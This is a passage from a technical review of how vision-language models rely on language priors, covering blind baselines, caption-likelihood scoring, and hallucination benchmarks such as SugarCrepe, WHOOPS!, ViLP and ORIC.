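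Two language models then scored both captions. Gandhi and colleagues kept a pair only if the average difference in total log-probability was at most 5 nats for objects and attributes, or 8 for relations. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so these limits still allow one caption to be up to about 150 or 3,000 times as probable as the other. The dog and sheep captions, 6 nats apart, would slightly exceed the limit for objects.

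Such limits leave clues behind, so Gandhi and colleagues also balanced the set as a whole. Before this step, GPT-2 scored the true caption higher in up to 75% of pairs, depending on the type. They removed 55 to 73% of the questions, until GPT-2, a plausibility model and a grammar model each scored the true caption higher about half the time. A scorer that relies on the language prior alone therefore gets about 50%, whereas it would get zero under paired scoring.

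The models' accuracy on this set is still well above 50%, so most of them must be using the image. On short statements about a single object, attribute or relation, CLIP averaged 69.5%, BLIP's matching score 80.7%, and four recent generative models between 86.1% and 90.4%. People reached about 94%. The generative models' accuracy was less than 2% lower, in relative terms, when the same replacement appeared in a full caption.

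These results don't show how well caption likelihood would do. Gandhi and colleagues asked the generative models whether the image showed what the caption described and used the probability of "yes" as the score, which is closer to a matching score than to caption likelihood. The balancing also didn't use a captioning model. Blind BLIP still scored about 75% on SugarCrepe after filtering, so a captioning model given noise instead of an image might also score above chance on this set.

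### Leading models with the image withheld

Tests on the largest commercial models mostly use questions with short answers, because the companies that make these models rarely give access to the probability of a whole caption. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four of the leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks without the images and videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images and videos.

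Dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them overstates how much the text contributes, because both scores include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. With five options per question, guessing alone gives 20%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%.

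A model's score without the image also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Without that notice, it often described an image that wasn't there and answered accordingly. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), only 9.2% of the answers given without the image mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing. Across the study's 28 models, accuracy was 35.5% with the images and 21.0% without.

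Other tests are harder to answer from the text alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the open models' accuracy on basic questions fell by 34 to 61 percentage points without the image. When models do answer correctly without it, the reasons are often simple. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a Korean exam benchmark, examined 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini had answered correctly without the image. In many, the text contained most of the necessary information or let the model rule out the other options. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that many correct answers given without the image came from models repeating one answer that happened to be common in the dataset.

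Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining 23% of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images was 15.4%, which is below chance. This score is a biased measure of vision because the procedure keeps only the questions that all three models answered incorrectly from the text alone. GPT-5.1 may often have chosen the answer suggested by the text over the one supported by the image, or these questions may be unusually hard to answer from the image.

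### What a high blind score leaves open

A high score without the image is evidence more about the test than about the model. In ARO's shuffled-caption test, the correct caption is both the more likely wording and the better match for the picture, so a model that ignored the picture and a model that used it fully could both score 99%. Asadi and colleagues likewise state that their results don't show that models never use images.

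If a model does much better with the image than without it, as BLIP does on SugarCrepe, the image must have changed some of its choices. The difference in accuracy is only the minimum share that changed. On ARO's relation captions, BLIP's accuracy was 87.6% with noise and 89.1% with the image, so the image changed at least 1.5% of the choices. It could have changed up to 23.3%, if it corrected all of the 12.4% that were wrong with noise and reversed 10.9% that were right. Even where the choice stayed the same, the image may have greatly changed the gap between the two captions' scores.

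## Tests that compare true and false captions with the image present

Whether the language prior ranks a false caption above a true one depends partly on how much their wording differs. Researchers have compared captions that differ by one word, captions written independently, and the same caption with different images, where the prior cancels out.

### One word changed

When two captions differ in one word, the words before it have the same probability in both, so the difference in score comes from the changed word and whatever follows it. One image in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* shows a cat on a bed next to an opened laptop, and the false caption ends in "keyboard" instead of "laptop". The scores differ only in the probabilities of those two words and of the end-of-caption marker that follows. The earlier words still affect how probable "laptop" and "keyboard"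 are, because "opened" comes before "laptop" more often than before "keyboard".

The dataset has almost 300,000 such pairs. The false word names an object of the same general kind that annotators did not find in the image, such as a motorcycle instead of a bicycle.

A captioning model from 2016 judged the true and false captions one at a time. It replaced each word with its own best guess and accepted the caption only if every replacement made the caption less probable. It accepted 39% of the true captions and 55% of the false ones. Overall, it judged 42.2% of the captions correctly, which is worse than chance. The majority of three human judges was right 92.9% of the time.

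These numbers don't show that the model ignored the image. The rule rejects a true caption if replacing a word with a synonym, such as "sofa" with "couch", would make it more probable. And the false captions, unlike the true ones, were selected for the dataset because another captioning model gave them a high probability. When the researchers marked the wrong word, the 2016 model chose the right correction 22.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. The rest of the sentence can also suggest the right word, so it is unknown how much of this accuracy came from the image.

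When captions differ only in a number, it is easier to predict which one the language prior will make more likely. In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) turned counting questions about photographs into statements, then changed the number to make a false caption, as in "There are four zebras" and "There are six zebras". One set balances the numbers in true and false captions, and another uses only the numbers from 0 to 3. In a third, adversarial set, the true number is at least 4 and the false one at most 3. Small numbers are far more common in training data, so if a model's scores mostly reflected the prior, its accuracy on this set would be below 50%.

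Chung and colleagues ran these tests on OFA, a captioning model from 2022 that can also produce a matching score. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the true caption scored higher. LXMERT is an older network that predicts whether an image and a text belong together.

| Counting set | CLIP | LXMERT | OFA, matching score | OFA, token likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62.1 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
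| Small numbers | 62.5 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| Adversarial | 57.5 | 42.6 | 72.0 | 66.8 |

LXMERT's accuracy drops below chance on the adversarial set, as expected from a bias toward common numbers. OFA's token likelihood does no worse there than on the balanced set, so the image must outweigh the prior in many pairs. The prior may still have an effect, since the matching score is more accurate than token likelihood by 5.2 points on the adversarial set but by at most 1.4 on the other sets.

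The adversarial set may also be easier because the numbers in its true and false captions are often far apart, and because some of the false captions are ungrammatical, such as "There are exactly 1 dish", which gives the true caption an advantage in wording.

The language prior favours a false caption more strongly when the false word is highly predictable. Chung and colleagues tested this with 723 decoloured pictures of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables. For about a third of the kinds, the average token likelihood was higher for the caption with the usual colour than for the one with "gray". Some of this may reflect a reasonable interpretation of the picture, since a person might well describe a tomato in a black-and-white photograph as red.

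Few newer models have likelihood results on tests like these. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) tested three newer generative models on VALSE, but put both captions in the prompt and asked the model to choose. A model given both captions may compare them and check the word that differs against the image, which it can't do when each caption is scored separately.

### The probability of a single word

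A false word can have a low probability without giving the whole caption a low score, because the score also depends on the other words. Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, tested whether the word's own probability is a better guide to correctness. They fine-tuned OFA on COCO captions and had it generate 25 candidate captions for each of 20,252 images. Normally, the model outputs the candidate with the highest total log-probability. They point out that a fluent, detailed caption with one wrong object can rank above a simpler, correct one.

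Their alternative checks only the words that name one of COCO's object categories. Starting from the top-ranked candidate, it outputs the first caption in which all of these words meet a probability threshold. If no caption passes, it keeps the original. They chose the threshold using other images, so that at least 99% of the object words above it were correct.

With the usual ranking, 2.79% of the captions named an object that was not in the image, and the threshold reduced this to 1.81%. Choosing the candidate with the best matching score reduced it only to 2.57% and produced captions that were much less similar to the human ones. A separate network trained to estimate whether each word was correct reduced the rate to 1.74%, only slightly lower than the threshold on the model's own probabilities.

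The share of named objects that were wrong also fell, from 1.78% to 1.24%, so vaguer captions can't fully explain the reduction in errors. They may explain part of it, because a caption that names none of the listed objects passes automatically. Both rankings used the same images and model, so the word probabilities already indicated that many of the false objects were suspect, but the sum over the caption had obscured this.

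The language prior still affects the probability of a single word, however, since "racket" is probable after "tennis" whatever the image shows.

### Captions that share few words

Captions from different sources may differ in how common their wording is. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) gave a captioning model the five most frequent captions in COCO's training set, which included "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" and "a large long train on a steel track". For each validation image, they kept only the captions that named an object missing from the image. On 73% of the images, the model assigned at least one of these false captions a higher likelihood than at least one human-written caption for the same image.

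The 73% is the share of images with at least one reversal, not the share of comparisons that the false caption won. With five stock captions and five human ones, each image has up to 25 chances for a reversal. If the comparisons were independent, a reversal rate of about 5% would produce the same result. The true rate could be considerably higher, because the same captions recur across comparisons.

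One example shows how large the gap in prior probability can be. For a picture of a boy on a skateboard, the caption "a boy shows off his arm cast on his skateboard" has an average log-likelihood of −3.03 per word, or about −30 in total. "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", which is also ten words long, scores higher. That exact sentence appears 122 times in roughly 566,000 training captions, a log-probability of about −8.4. To rank it below the true caption, the model would have to give it a probability, given the picture, around three billion times lower than its frequency in training.

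The image can substantially lower the false caption's probability at only a few words. After "a man holding a tennis", the preceding words make the rest of the sentence highly predictable. Most of the reduction would therefore have to come at "man", "holding" and "tennis", with each word becoming about 1,500 times less probable. A false statement in familiar wording thus loses probability mainly where it begins, and the words that complete it can remain probable.

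The captioning model in that experiment dates from 2018, but current systems can have the same problem. In the test by Ko and colleagues, VideoChat-Flash, a video model with 7 billion parameters, ranked one text first for 374 of 1,003 videos. That text was correct for at most one video, so it alone limited accuracy to about 63%. Ko and colleagues observed that long, repetitive texts tend to get high likelihoods. Repetition makes later words easy to predict from earlier ones, even without the video.

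They also trained the model in the other direction, to predict a video's features from a text. Scored this way, the videos mostly matched their own descriptions. But when the task was to find a video for a given text, this score was biased towards videos with static scenes, which are easy to continue from their first seconds, much as repetitive text is. The bias thus seems to affect whatever the model has to predict, whether text or video.

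### One caption with several images

Suppose the scores of 5,000 captions for 5,000 images fill a grid, with a row for each caption and a column for each image. A high prior raises every score in a caption's row by the same amount. This doesn't change which image scores highest in that row, but it can give the caption the highest score in many columns.

Lin and colleagues used BLIP's scores to choose a caption for each image, by taking the highest score in a column, and an image for each caption, by taking the highest score in a row. The table shows how often the first choice was correct, for the caption likelihood and for BLIP's matching score. COCO and Flickr30k are standard collections of photographs with several human-written captions each. The table's other rows use random samples of BLIP's training data.

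| Test set | Choosing a caption: likelihood | Choosing a caption: matching score | Choosing an image: likelihood | Choosing an image: matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 19.7 | 71.9 | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| Flickr30k | 34.6 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| Training data, 100 pairs | 59.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| Training data, 2,000 pairs | 32.8 | 87.2 | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| Training data, 5,000 pairs | 25.1 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 81.9 |

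On COCO, choosing by likelihood gets the right image slightly more often than choosing by the matching score, but gets a right caption less than a third as often. With the matching score, choosing a caption is easier than choosing an image, probably because any of an image's human captions counts as correct, so the caption task isn't harder in itself.

The comparison is cleaner in the samples of training data, because each image has one caption and the number of candidates is the same in both directions. With 5,000 pairs, the same grid of likelihoods picks out the correct image for 84.4% of captions and the correct caption for 25.1% of images. Increasing the sample from 100 pairs to 5,000 lowers accuracy by 12.6 points in choosing images and 33.9 points in choosing captions. A larger sample is more likely to include captions with very high priors, and each of these is a candidate for every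 image.

The gap between the two directions shows that the language prior determines many rankings. Like the earlier test on 1,000 training pairs, it doesn't show that BLIP exaggerates that prior.

BLIP's likelihood does much better at choosing captions on SugarCrepe, where the false caption is a small edit of the true one. The score evidently contains a good deal of information about the image. This information is enough when the captions have similar priors or when one caption is compared across images, but often not when the captions being compared for an image have very different priors. Poor accuracy in choosing captions is therefore weak evidence that a score doesn't depend on the image.

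Petryk and colleagues also compared two photographs for the same caption, using about 6,500 captions from SVO-Probes, a dataset about verbs. For example, one photograph showed a person swimming in water and the other showed a person walking in it. The probability of the verb alone was higher for the correct photograph 89.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for OFA's matching score. The difference was larger for the smallest version of OFA, with 81.3% for the verb's probability and 65.3% for the matching score.

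On Winoground, where either the caption or the image can vary, OFA's average token probability beat its matching score only at choosing images. The image score was 27.0% with token probability and 10.3% with the matching score, while the text scores were 29.3% and 30.8%. Comparing images for a fixed caption cancels the language prior, but this doesn't help if the model can't tell the two images apart. OFA's 27.0% is barely above the 25% expected by chance, and BLIP's likelihood got only 21.5%.

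Newer results mostly agree, but the differences are smaller. In tests by Lin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 has a text score of 25.7% and an image score of 42.1% on EqBen. On Winoground, the two scores are almost equal, at 36.3% and 37.0%, perhaps because Winoground's reordered captions have more similar priors.

Chung and colleagues repeated the COCO comparison in 2025 with OFA. Choosing captions by token likelihood gave a correct caption for 33.4% of the images, compared with 42.1% for the matching score. When the task was to choose an image for each caption, token likelihood was right for 38.0% of the captions and the matching score for 35.3%. The pattern is the same as BLIP's, but the gap in choosing captions is much smaller. One likely reason is that CLIP first narrowed the captions to 20 per image, which would have removed most of the irrelevant stock phrases.

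Another difference is that Chung and colleagues average the probabilities instead of their logarithms. They also report a corrected score, which averages the logarithms and subtracts the caption's average for a black picture. The subtraction can't change which image ranks first for a given caption, yet the corrected score found the right image for 55.6% of the captions, compared with 38.0% for the uncorrected score. By their formulas, this gain must come from averaging logarithms, so the usual form of the likelihood would have beaten the matching score by about 20 points.

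The same change of formula probably explains an apparent exception. On SVO-Probes, scored by Winoground's rules, OFA's token likelihood was worse at choosing images (21.5%) than at choosing captions (31.8%). The corrected score reached 50.1% for images, and the subtraction can't have contributed to that increase either.

### Captions generated for unfamiliar images

The likelihood can also indicate that an image is unlike the training data, even when nobody supplies a caption to check. Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022), in *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, had six captioning models describe ordinary COCO photographs and eight sets of images unlike the training data. These sets included random noise, cartoon faces, damaged photographs and photographs of objects absent from the training data, such as dolphins. A familiar animal in an unusual place would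 not count as unlike the training data.

Each image's score was the likelihood of the caption the model generated for it. To measure how well the score separated ordinary images from unfamiliar ones, Shalev and colleagues calculated how often a random ordinary image scored higher than a random unfamiliar one. Across all eight sets combined, the ordinary image scored higher 82 to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Two methods that used an image classifier's confidence reached 73% and 76%.

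A model that ignored the image would give a caption the same probability whatever the image, and the result would be 50%. The image must therefore affect the score. As one would expect, nouns, verbs and adjectives had lower average probabilities for unfamiliar images, while articles, adverbs and prepositions had about the same probabilities for both groups.

A low likelihood in this test doesn't show that the caption is false. Both the image and the caption change from one score to the next, so a lower score could partly reflect a less common sentence. When the image is random noise, the model also has nothing to narrow down the possible captions, so it spreads its probability over sentences about many different subjects, and even the most likely one gets a small share.

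Results also depended on how the captions were generated, and were strongest with beam search, which keeps several partial captions and extends the most probable ones. When one of the models drew each word at random from the ten most probable, its result for photographs with unknown objects fell from 74% to 56%. Random draws sometimes produce improbable words for ordinary photographs too, which makes these harder to distinguish from photographs with unknown objects.

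Photographs with objects the models had never learned to name were hard to distinguish from ordinary ones even with beam search. In detailed results for four of the models, an ordinary photograph received a more probable caption than random noise did 95 to 99% of the time, but a more probable caption than a photograph with an unknown object did only 73 to 77% of the time.

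## Tests with images that contain something out of place

In a picture of a sheep in a living room, the animal and the room are both familiar to a captioning model, and only the combination is odd. A dolphin, by contrast, may be unfamiliar to the model in any setting. Images with something out of place can test whether a caption's likelihood indicates that the picture is odd, and whether the likelihood is higher for a caption that describes the odd thing correctly than for one that describes what would usually be there. A model can pass the second test and fail the first. For example, its score may be higher for "a sheep in a living room" than for "a dog in a living room" without indicating that sheep don't belong there.

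### Whether the score drops for an odd picture

To answer the first question, researchers would score a caption that is true of two pictures differing only in the odd element, such as "A man with white hair holding something" for Einstein with a smartphone and Einstein with a notebook. They would use the same model to score a false caption for both pictures, such as one about a young woman. If the false caption lowered the score but the smartphone did not, the score would be sensitive to errors in the caption but not to oddness in the picture.

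Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, although suitable pictures exist. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues made ordinary counterparts for about 100 of the strange WHOOPS! images. Under probability theory, the score can drop for a strange image but doesn't have to, because the picture's rarity cancels out of the score.

The closest evidence comes from Shalev and colleagues, who tested photographs containing unknown objects. Cropping the photographs to these objects hardly changed how well the scores separated them from ordinary photographs, so the objects themselves probably caused the low scores. Because the objects appeared in natural scenes, this doesn't show how the score responds to an object that clashes with its surroundings.

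A low score can also mean only that the picture comes from a different dataset. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) found that average sentence likelihood was consistently higher for COCO images than for NoCaps images showing objects outside COCO's categories. Many vision-language models learn from COCO captions, so a fixed threshold for odd pictures would also flag many that merely differ from those in COCO. This is one reason to compare matched pairs.

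### Detecting strange images from their descriptions

Other studies test whether a model can identify strange images without using caption likelihood. BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP that connects an image encoder to a large language model, classified images in the WHOOPS! pairs as strange or ordinary with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised this to 73%. A majority vote of three human judges was 92% accurate.

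Bitton-Guetta and colleagues also gave the text-only model GPT-3 a caption in place of the image. GPT-3 classified 59% of the images correctly from BLIP-2's captions and 74% from captions written by people. A one-sentence caption can be enough for GPT-3 to do as well as the fine-tuned BLIP-2, provided that it mentions the odd element, but captioning models often leave that element out. In an example from *VLIS* (2023), the vision-language model LLaVA described a duck swimming with rubber ducks as "a large bird with three ducklings".

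*Don't Fight Hallucinations, Use Them* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on the assumption that a model describes strange pictures inconsistently. LLaVA writes five one-sentence statements about the image. A second network, trained to classify whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, scores every pair of statements. The detector sorts these scores into two clusters and uses the average of the lower cluster to measure how realistic the image is.

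This method classified 72.5% of the WHOOPS! images correctly, compared with 52.5% when Rykov and colleagues asked the same LLaVA model directly whether each image was unusual. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because they tried nine combinations of judging network and summary method on these images, and the other eight scored between 55 and 64%. The method also had clues other than contradictions. LLaVA's statements sometimes included words like "digital" or "rendering", and the method classified 76% of the images with such words as strange. For a camel with two heads, LLaVA generated a statement that the image was digitally manipulated, so it had evidently detected the oddity.

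Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Looking Glass*, replaced the contradiction scores with a small classifier trained on encoded versions of the statements. They also made WEIRD, a set of 824 images, some strange and some ordinary, by having GPT-4o write descriptions and an image generator draw them. The table shows the percentage of images each method classified correctly. The statements come from a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters.

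| Method | WHOOPS! | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B, asked whether the image is unusual | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 2, given only the statements | 73.0 | 82.9 |
| Classifier trained on the statements | 73.5 | 87.6 |
| Classifier trained on LLaVA 13B's internal activations | 73.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o, given the image | 79.9 | 81.6 |
| People | 92.0 | 82.2 |

The trained classifier scores higher than people on WEIRD, which suggests that it also uses clues unrelated to strangeness. Some of what it learned carries over between datasets, since a version trained only on WHOOPS! scored 83.1% on WEIRD. However, the WEIRD descriptions were modeled on WHOOPS! examples.

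This classifier doesn't seem to depend on contradictions. For a picture of a man vacuuming a beach, it gave the most weight to the statement describing this and little to one about the vacuum cleaner's colour. The two statements are consistent, but the first has a low prior probability. When a caption is accurate, a low prior probability is a sign that the picture is odd. Subtracting the prior to check whether a caption is true would remove this sign.

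LLaVA 13B's internal activations also contain much more information about an image's strangeness than its answers do, although the result Rykov and colleagues report is the best from several layers and input settings. It is unknown whether any of this information affects the model's caption likelihoods.

### Incongruity and plain mismatch

A score can also drop because the caption and the picture disagree, even if nothing in the picture is odd. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tested whether models can tell an intended mismatch from an accidental one. The researchers took 1,000 social-media pictures with sarcastic captions and added two captions to each, a literal description of the picture and a description of a similar picture. They then asked four models whether each caption was sarcastic and computed the score as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

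Qwen2.5-VL scored a sarcastic caption higher than a mismatched one 90% of the time. But on yes-or-no questions it answered "no" to almost everything, so it classified both captions correctly for only 13.4% of the pictures, compared with 25% for guessing. A continuous score can therefore reflect a distinction that is missing from the yes-or-no answers.

However, this distinction may have little to do with the picture. A text-only classifier labelled 99.6% of the captions correctly, because people had written the sarcastic captions and models had written the others. Without the pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the pairs rose to 55.3%. The test also uses clashes between a caption and a picture, so the results don't show whether a model would detect a clash within a picture.

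### The grey fruit

The grey-fruit experiment by Chung and colleagues is the most direct evidence on the second question, whether the correct description gets the higher score. OFA's token likelihood was higher for the natural colour than for "gray" for about a third of the 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables. After Chung and colleagues subtracted the score each caption got with a black picture, the natural colour scored higher for only one kind.

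In their retrieval tests, much of the apparent benefit of this correction came from averaging logarithms instead of probabilities. Here the improvement probably comes mostly from the subtraction, because the two captions differ in a single word and both kinds of average will nearly always rank them the same way for a given picture.

But Chung and colleagues tested only the grey pictures. For any one fruit, the subtraction shifts the comparison between the two captions by the same amount in every picture. If the shift towards "gray" were large enough, the corrected score would pass this test perfectly but also favour "gray" for a red tomato. They could have checked for this with the pictures of fruit in natural colours, which are also in the dataset. The grey and coloured pictures would also suit the missing experiment on the first question, since a caption such as "This is a tomato" is true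 of both.

The images in WHOOPS! are less ambiguous than these grey pictures, which could be mistaken for black-and-white photographs. Its designers went through about 25 versions of each image and checked that other people recognised what was strange about it.

### Errors and omissions in captions of strange pictures

Bitton-Guetta and colleagues had BLIP-2 write captions for 100 strange images, their ordinary counterparts and 100 similar photographs. Human judges accepted 89% of the captions for the ordinary images, whether generated or photographed, and 49% of the captions for the strange ones. In 43% of the pairs of generated images, BLIP-2 described the ordinary image correctly and the strange one incorrectly, and the reverse happened in 2%. So the artificial look of the images can't explain the difference.

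Some of the errors are clear cases of prior override, in which the model gives the answer its language prior favors instead of the one the image shows. BLIP-2 captioned an image of a skater on a wooden floor "a person is skating on an ice rink". In such cases the model probably gave the false caption a higher likelihood than an accurate one, since caption generation searches for likely sentences.

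Other captions failed because they left something out. The judges rejected a caption that omitted a lightning bolt and another that described the guitarist Slash only as a man in a top hat. The published results don't separate false captions from incomplete ones, so the rate of prior override could be well below 51%. Omissions may also lead judges to reject more captions of strange pictures than of ordinary ones, because an ordinary picture often has no single element that a caption must mention. Even a false caption could result from poor recognition, since the unusual element may be harder to identify than the one it replaced.

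A separate WHOOPS! task measures the preference for detail. It pairs a specific caption, such as "A panda hunting for salmon", with a vaguer one that is also true, such as "A bear hunting for fish". Given only the captions, the language model Flan-T5 rated the vaguer one as more likely in 85% of cases. Given the images too, and with no further training, CLIP, CoCa, BLIP and BLIP-2 preferred the specific caption in 70 to 77% of cases. If these models' preferences without the images resemble Flan-T5's, the images must often have outweighed them.

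The best result on this task, 94%, came from a BLIP-2 model that Bitton-Guetta and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with blank images, compared with 84% for the fine-tuned version given real images. Both captions are true and the more specific one always counts as correct, so the blank-image model had probably learned to choose the more detailed sentence. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues therefore recommend the task only for models without such fine-tuning. The blank-image model did poorly on questions about the images, giving the exact answer to 4%, compared with 21% for the fine-tuned model that could see them.

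### Unexpected objects and difficult objects

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how hard an object is to name from how well it fits the scene. They started with COCO photographs that contain no people or animals and used an image editor to replace one object, such as a laptop in an office, with another of similar real-world size. The new object was closely, moderately or distantly related to the scene. As a control, they replaced objects with others of the same kind. Six vision-language models had to name the object in a marked region, so the test measures short answers, not the likelihood of a caption.

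Average accuracy was about 80% for both the original objects and replacements of the same kind, so editing the images evidently did little harm. Accuracy fell to about 50% for new objects that suited the scene and 40% for those that suited it moderately or poorly. Only about 10 points of the 40-point drop therefore accompany a poorer fit. The original objects came from a few common COCO categories, whereas the replacements were more varied and probably harder to name. The scoring was also strict, with "bus" counting as wrong for a car.

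Merlo and colleagues also covered the surroundings with visual noise, which gave better evidence that the scene misleads models. For objects that clashed with the scene, accuracy rose steadily as the surroundings became harder to see. The object stayed the same, so its rarity can't explain the improvement. Moderate noise also helped with most other objects, perhaps by making the marked region stand out, but complete noise helped less with these.

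The same reliance on context is useful when the object is hard to see. With moderate noise over the object, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements. They were apparently guessing what usually belongs in such a place, a sensible strategy for ordinary photographs. Merlo and colleagues conclude that models use context adaptively. In a closer analysis of LLaVA-OneVision, a small model, correct answers were closer in meaning to the scene when noise covered the object, but not when it covered only the surroundings. It is reasonable to rely more on a prior when the visual evidence is weak, but the errors on clearly visible odd objects show that the models don't reduce this reliance enough when the evidence is strong.

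When LLaVA-OneVision named an object, it gave more attention (weight in its internal calculations) to the object's image patches if the object clashed with the scene, even when it named the object incorrectly. The pattern also appeared in VISIONS, a set of 1,136 photographs of real objects in suitable and unsuitable rooms, so traces of image editing can't be the only cause. However, attention was lowest for objects that fitted moderately well and rose again for those that fitted best, so high attention alone doesn't identify an odd object.

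### Unexpected objects in unedited photographs

For *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) searched COCO photographs for out-of-place objects instead of editing images. They gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in each photograph, without the photograph itself, and asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there too. If GPT-5 answered no but the object was present, they used it for a question whose correct answer was "yes". For the "no" questions, they used CLIP to choose absent objects that would have suited the scene, such as a ball on a baseball field. The test has 1,000 questions of each kind.

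GPT-5 correctly reported 70.9% of the unexpected objects and rejected 88.6% of the expected objects that were absent. The best of the 18 vision-language models, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, reported 74.6% and rejected 84.7%. Both models overlooked unexpected objects more often than they reported absent ones. For GPT-5, this difference may partly reflect the selection of unexpected objects, which kept exactly those that GPT-5 itself had rated unlikely.

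Li and colleagues first ran a small trial with 50 questions about ordinary objects and 50 about surprising ones in the same photographs. The models' combined score for "yes" and "no" questions dropped from 96–100 for ordinary objects to about 60 for surprising ones. They argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the photographs were identical. But a surprising object, such as a distant vehicle beside a baseball field, may be much harder to see than an ordinary one, such as a bat.

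Their comparison by object size is more convincing. The table shows the percentage of present objects that two models reported in ORIC and in POPE, an earlier test in which the objects usually suit the scene.

| Object size | GPT-5, POPE | GPT-5, ORIC | Qwen3-VL, POPE | Qwen3-VL, ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2 | 67.9 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Medium | 88.5 | 71.7 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
| Large | 94.3 | 84.3 | 96.4 | 85.2 |

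At every size, detection rates were 10 to 17 points lower for unexpected objects than for ordinary ones. Size mattered at least as much, since both models found large unexpected objects more often than small ordinary ones. The comparison doesn't control for how common the objects are or how much of each is hidden.

Two object detectors, which locate named objects and don't generate text, had combined scores of about 72, compared with about 79 for GPT-5 and 80 for Qwen3-VL. A language model's expectations about sentences therefore can't be the only source of difficulty. The detectors may have learned associations between objects and scenes, or the objects may be hard to recognise. One detector found 91.7% of the unexpected objects, but it also reported 44.9% of the absent ones as present.

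Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL on 600 similar questions, which raised its combined score from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from rejecting absent objects, where accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. The share of unexpected objects the model found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

### The same question with three pictures

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept the text fixed and changed the picture. Their test, ViLP, has 300 questions with three generated pictures each. The expected answer is right for one picture and wrong for the other two. For example, a question about the shape of a soccer ball comes with a picture of a ring-shaped ball. In the main version, a sentence before the question states the usual fact.

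Without a picture, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92.3% of the time and never gave the answer that an unexpected picture requires. With the pictures, it was right on 91.0% of the expected ones and 66.2% of the unexpected ones, so the picture changed its answer in about two thirds of the unexpected cases. The language prior overrode the picture in at most the remaining third, because some of those answers may be other mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest model score on the unexpected pictures, 70.0%, while people scored 98.3%. These models date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better.

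The artificial look of the pictures is again unlikely to explain the low scores, because Luo and colleagues found that more realistic versions could make the task harder. But some of the lowest scores have another cause. A LLaVA model with 72 billion parameters scored 1.7%, largely because it wrote detailed analyses when the test required a single word.

Adding the sentence with the usual fact lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters on the unexpected pictures from 41.5% to 35.3%, as one would expect if the sentence strengthened the prior. But it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.2%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence clarified what the question was about. If so, some of GPT-4o's errors without the sentence came from misreading the question, not from ignoring the picture.

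Luo and colleagues also blurred, shrank and pixelated the pictures. Accuracy on the unexpected pictures fell quickly, as it should if the answers depended on visible details. But GPT-4o also did worse on degraded versions of the expected pictures than it had with no picture, so it didn't simply return to the expected answer when details were hard to see.

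## What the errors in generated captions resemble

BLIP-2's caption for a picture of a wooden floor describes an ice rink, a mistake that a text-only model might also have made. Researchers have tried to measure this resemblance by collecting a captioning model's mistakes and checking whether a text-only model would have predicted the same wrong word, and whether an image-only model would have. This method changes neither the image nor the network, so it can show what the errors resemble but not directly what caused them.

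### Image consistency and language consistency

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced this approach for captions that name an object missing from the picture. They considered only COCO's 80 object categories and counted an object as present if COCO's labels or any of the human captions included it. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions named at least one absent object.

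"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" compares the wrong words in captions with the predictions of two other models. The image model is a classifier that uses the same visual features as the captioning models and estimates how likely each object is to be in the picture. The probability it gives a wrong word is that word's image consistency. The language model is a recurrent network trained only on COCO captions. Language consistency is one divided by the wrong word's rank among this network's predictions, so it is 1 for the most probable word and 0.1 for the tenth.

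In their example, a model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The language model's top predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", which gives "fork" a language consistency of 1. The image model's top predictions were "bowl", "broccoli", "carrot" and "dining table", so the error resembles the language model's predictions more than the image model's. Image consistency is a probability and language consistency depends on a rank, so equal averages would not mean that a captioning model's errors resemble both sets of predictions equally. The scores are more useful for comparing captioning models with each other.

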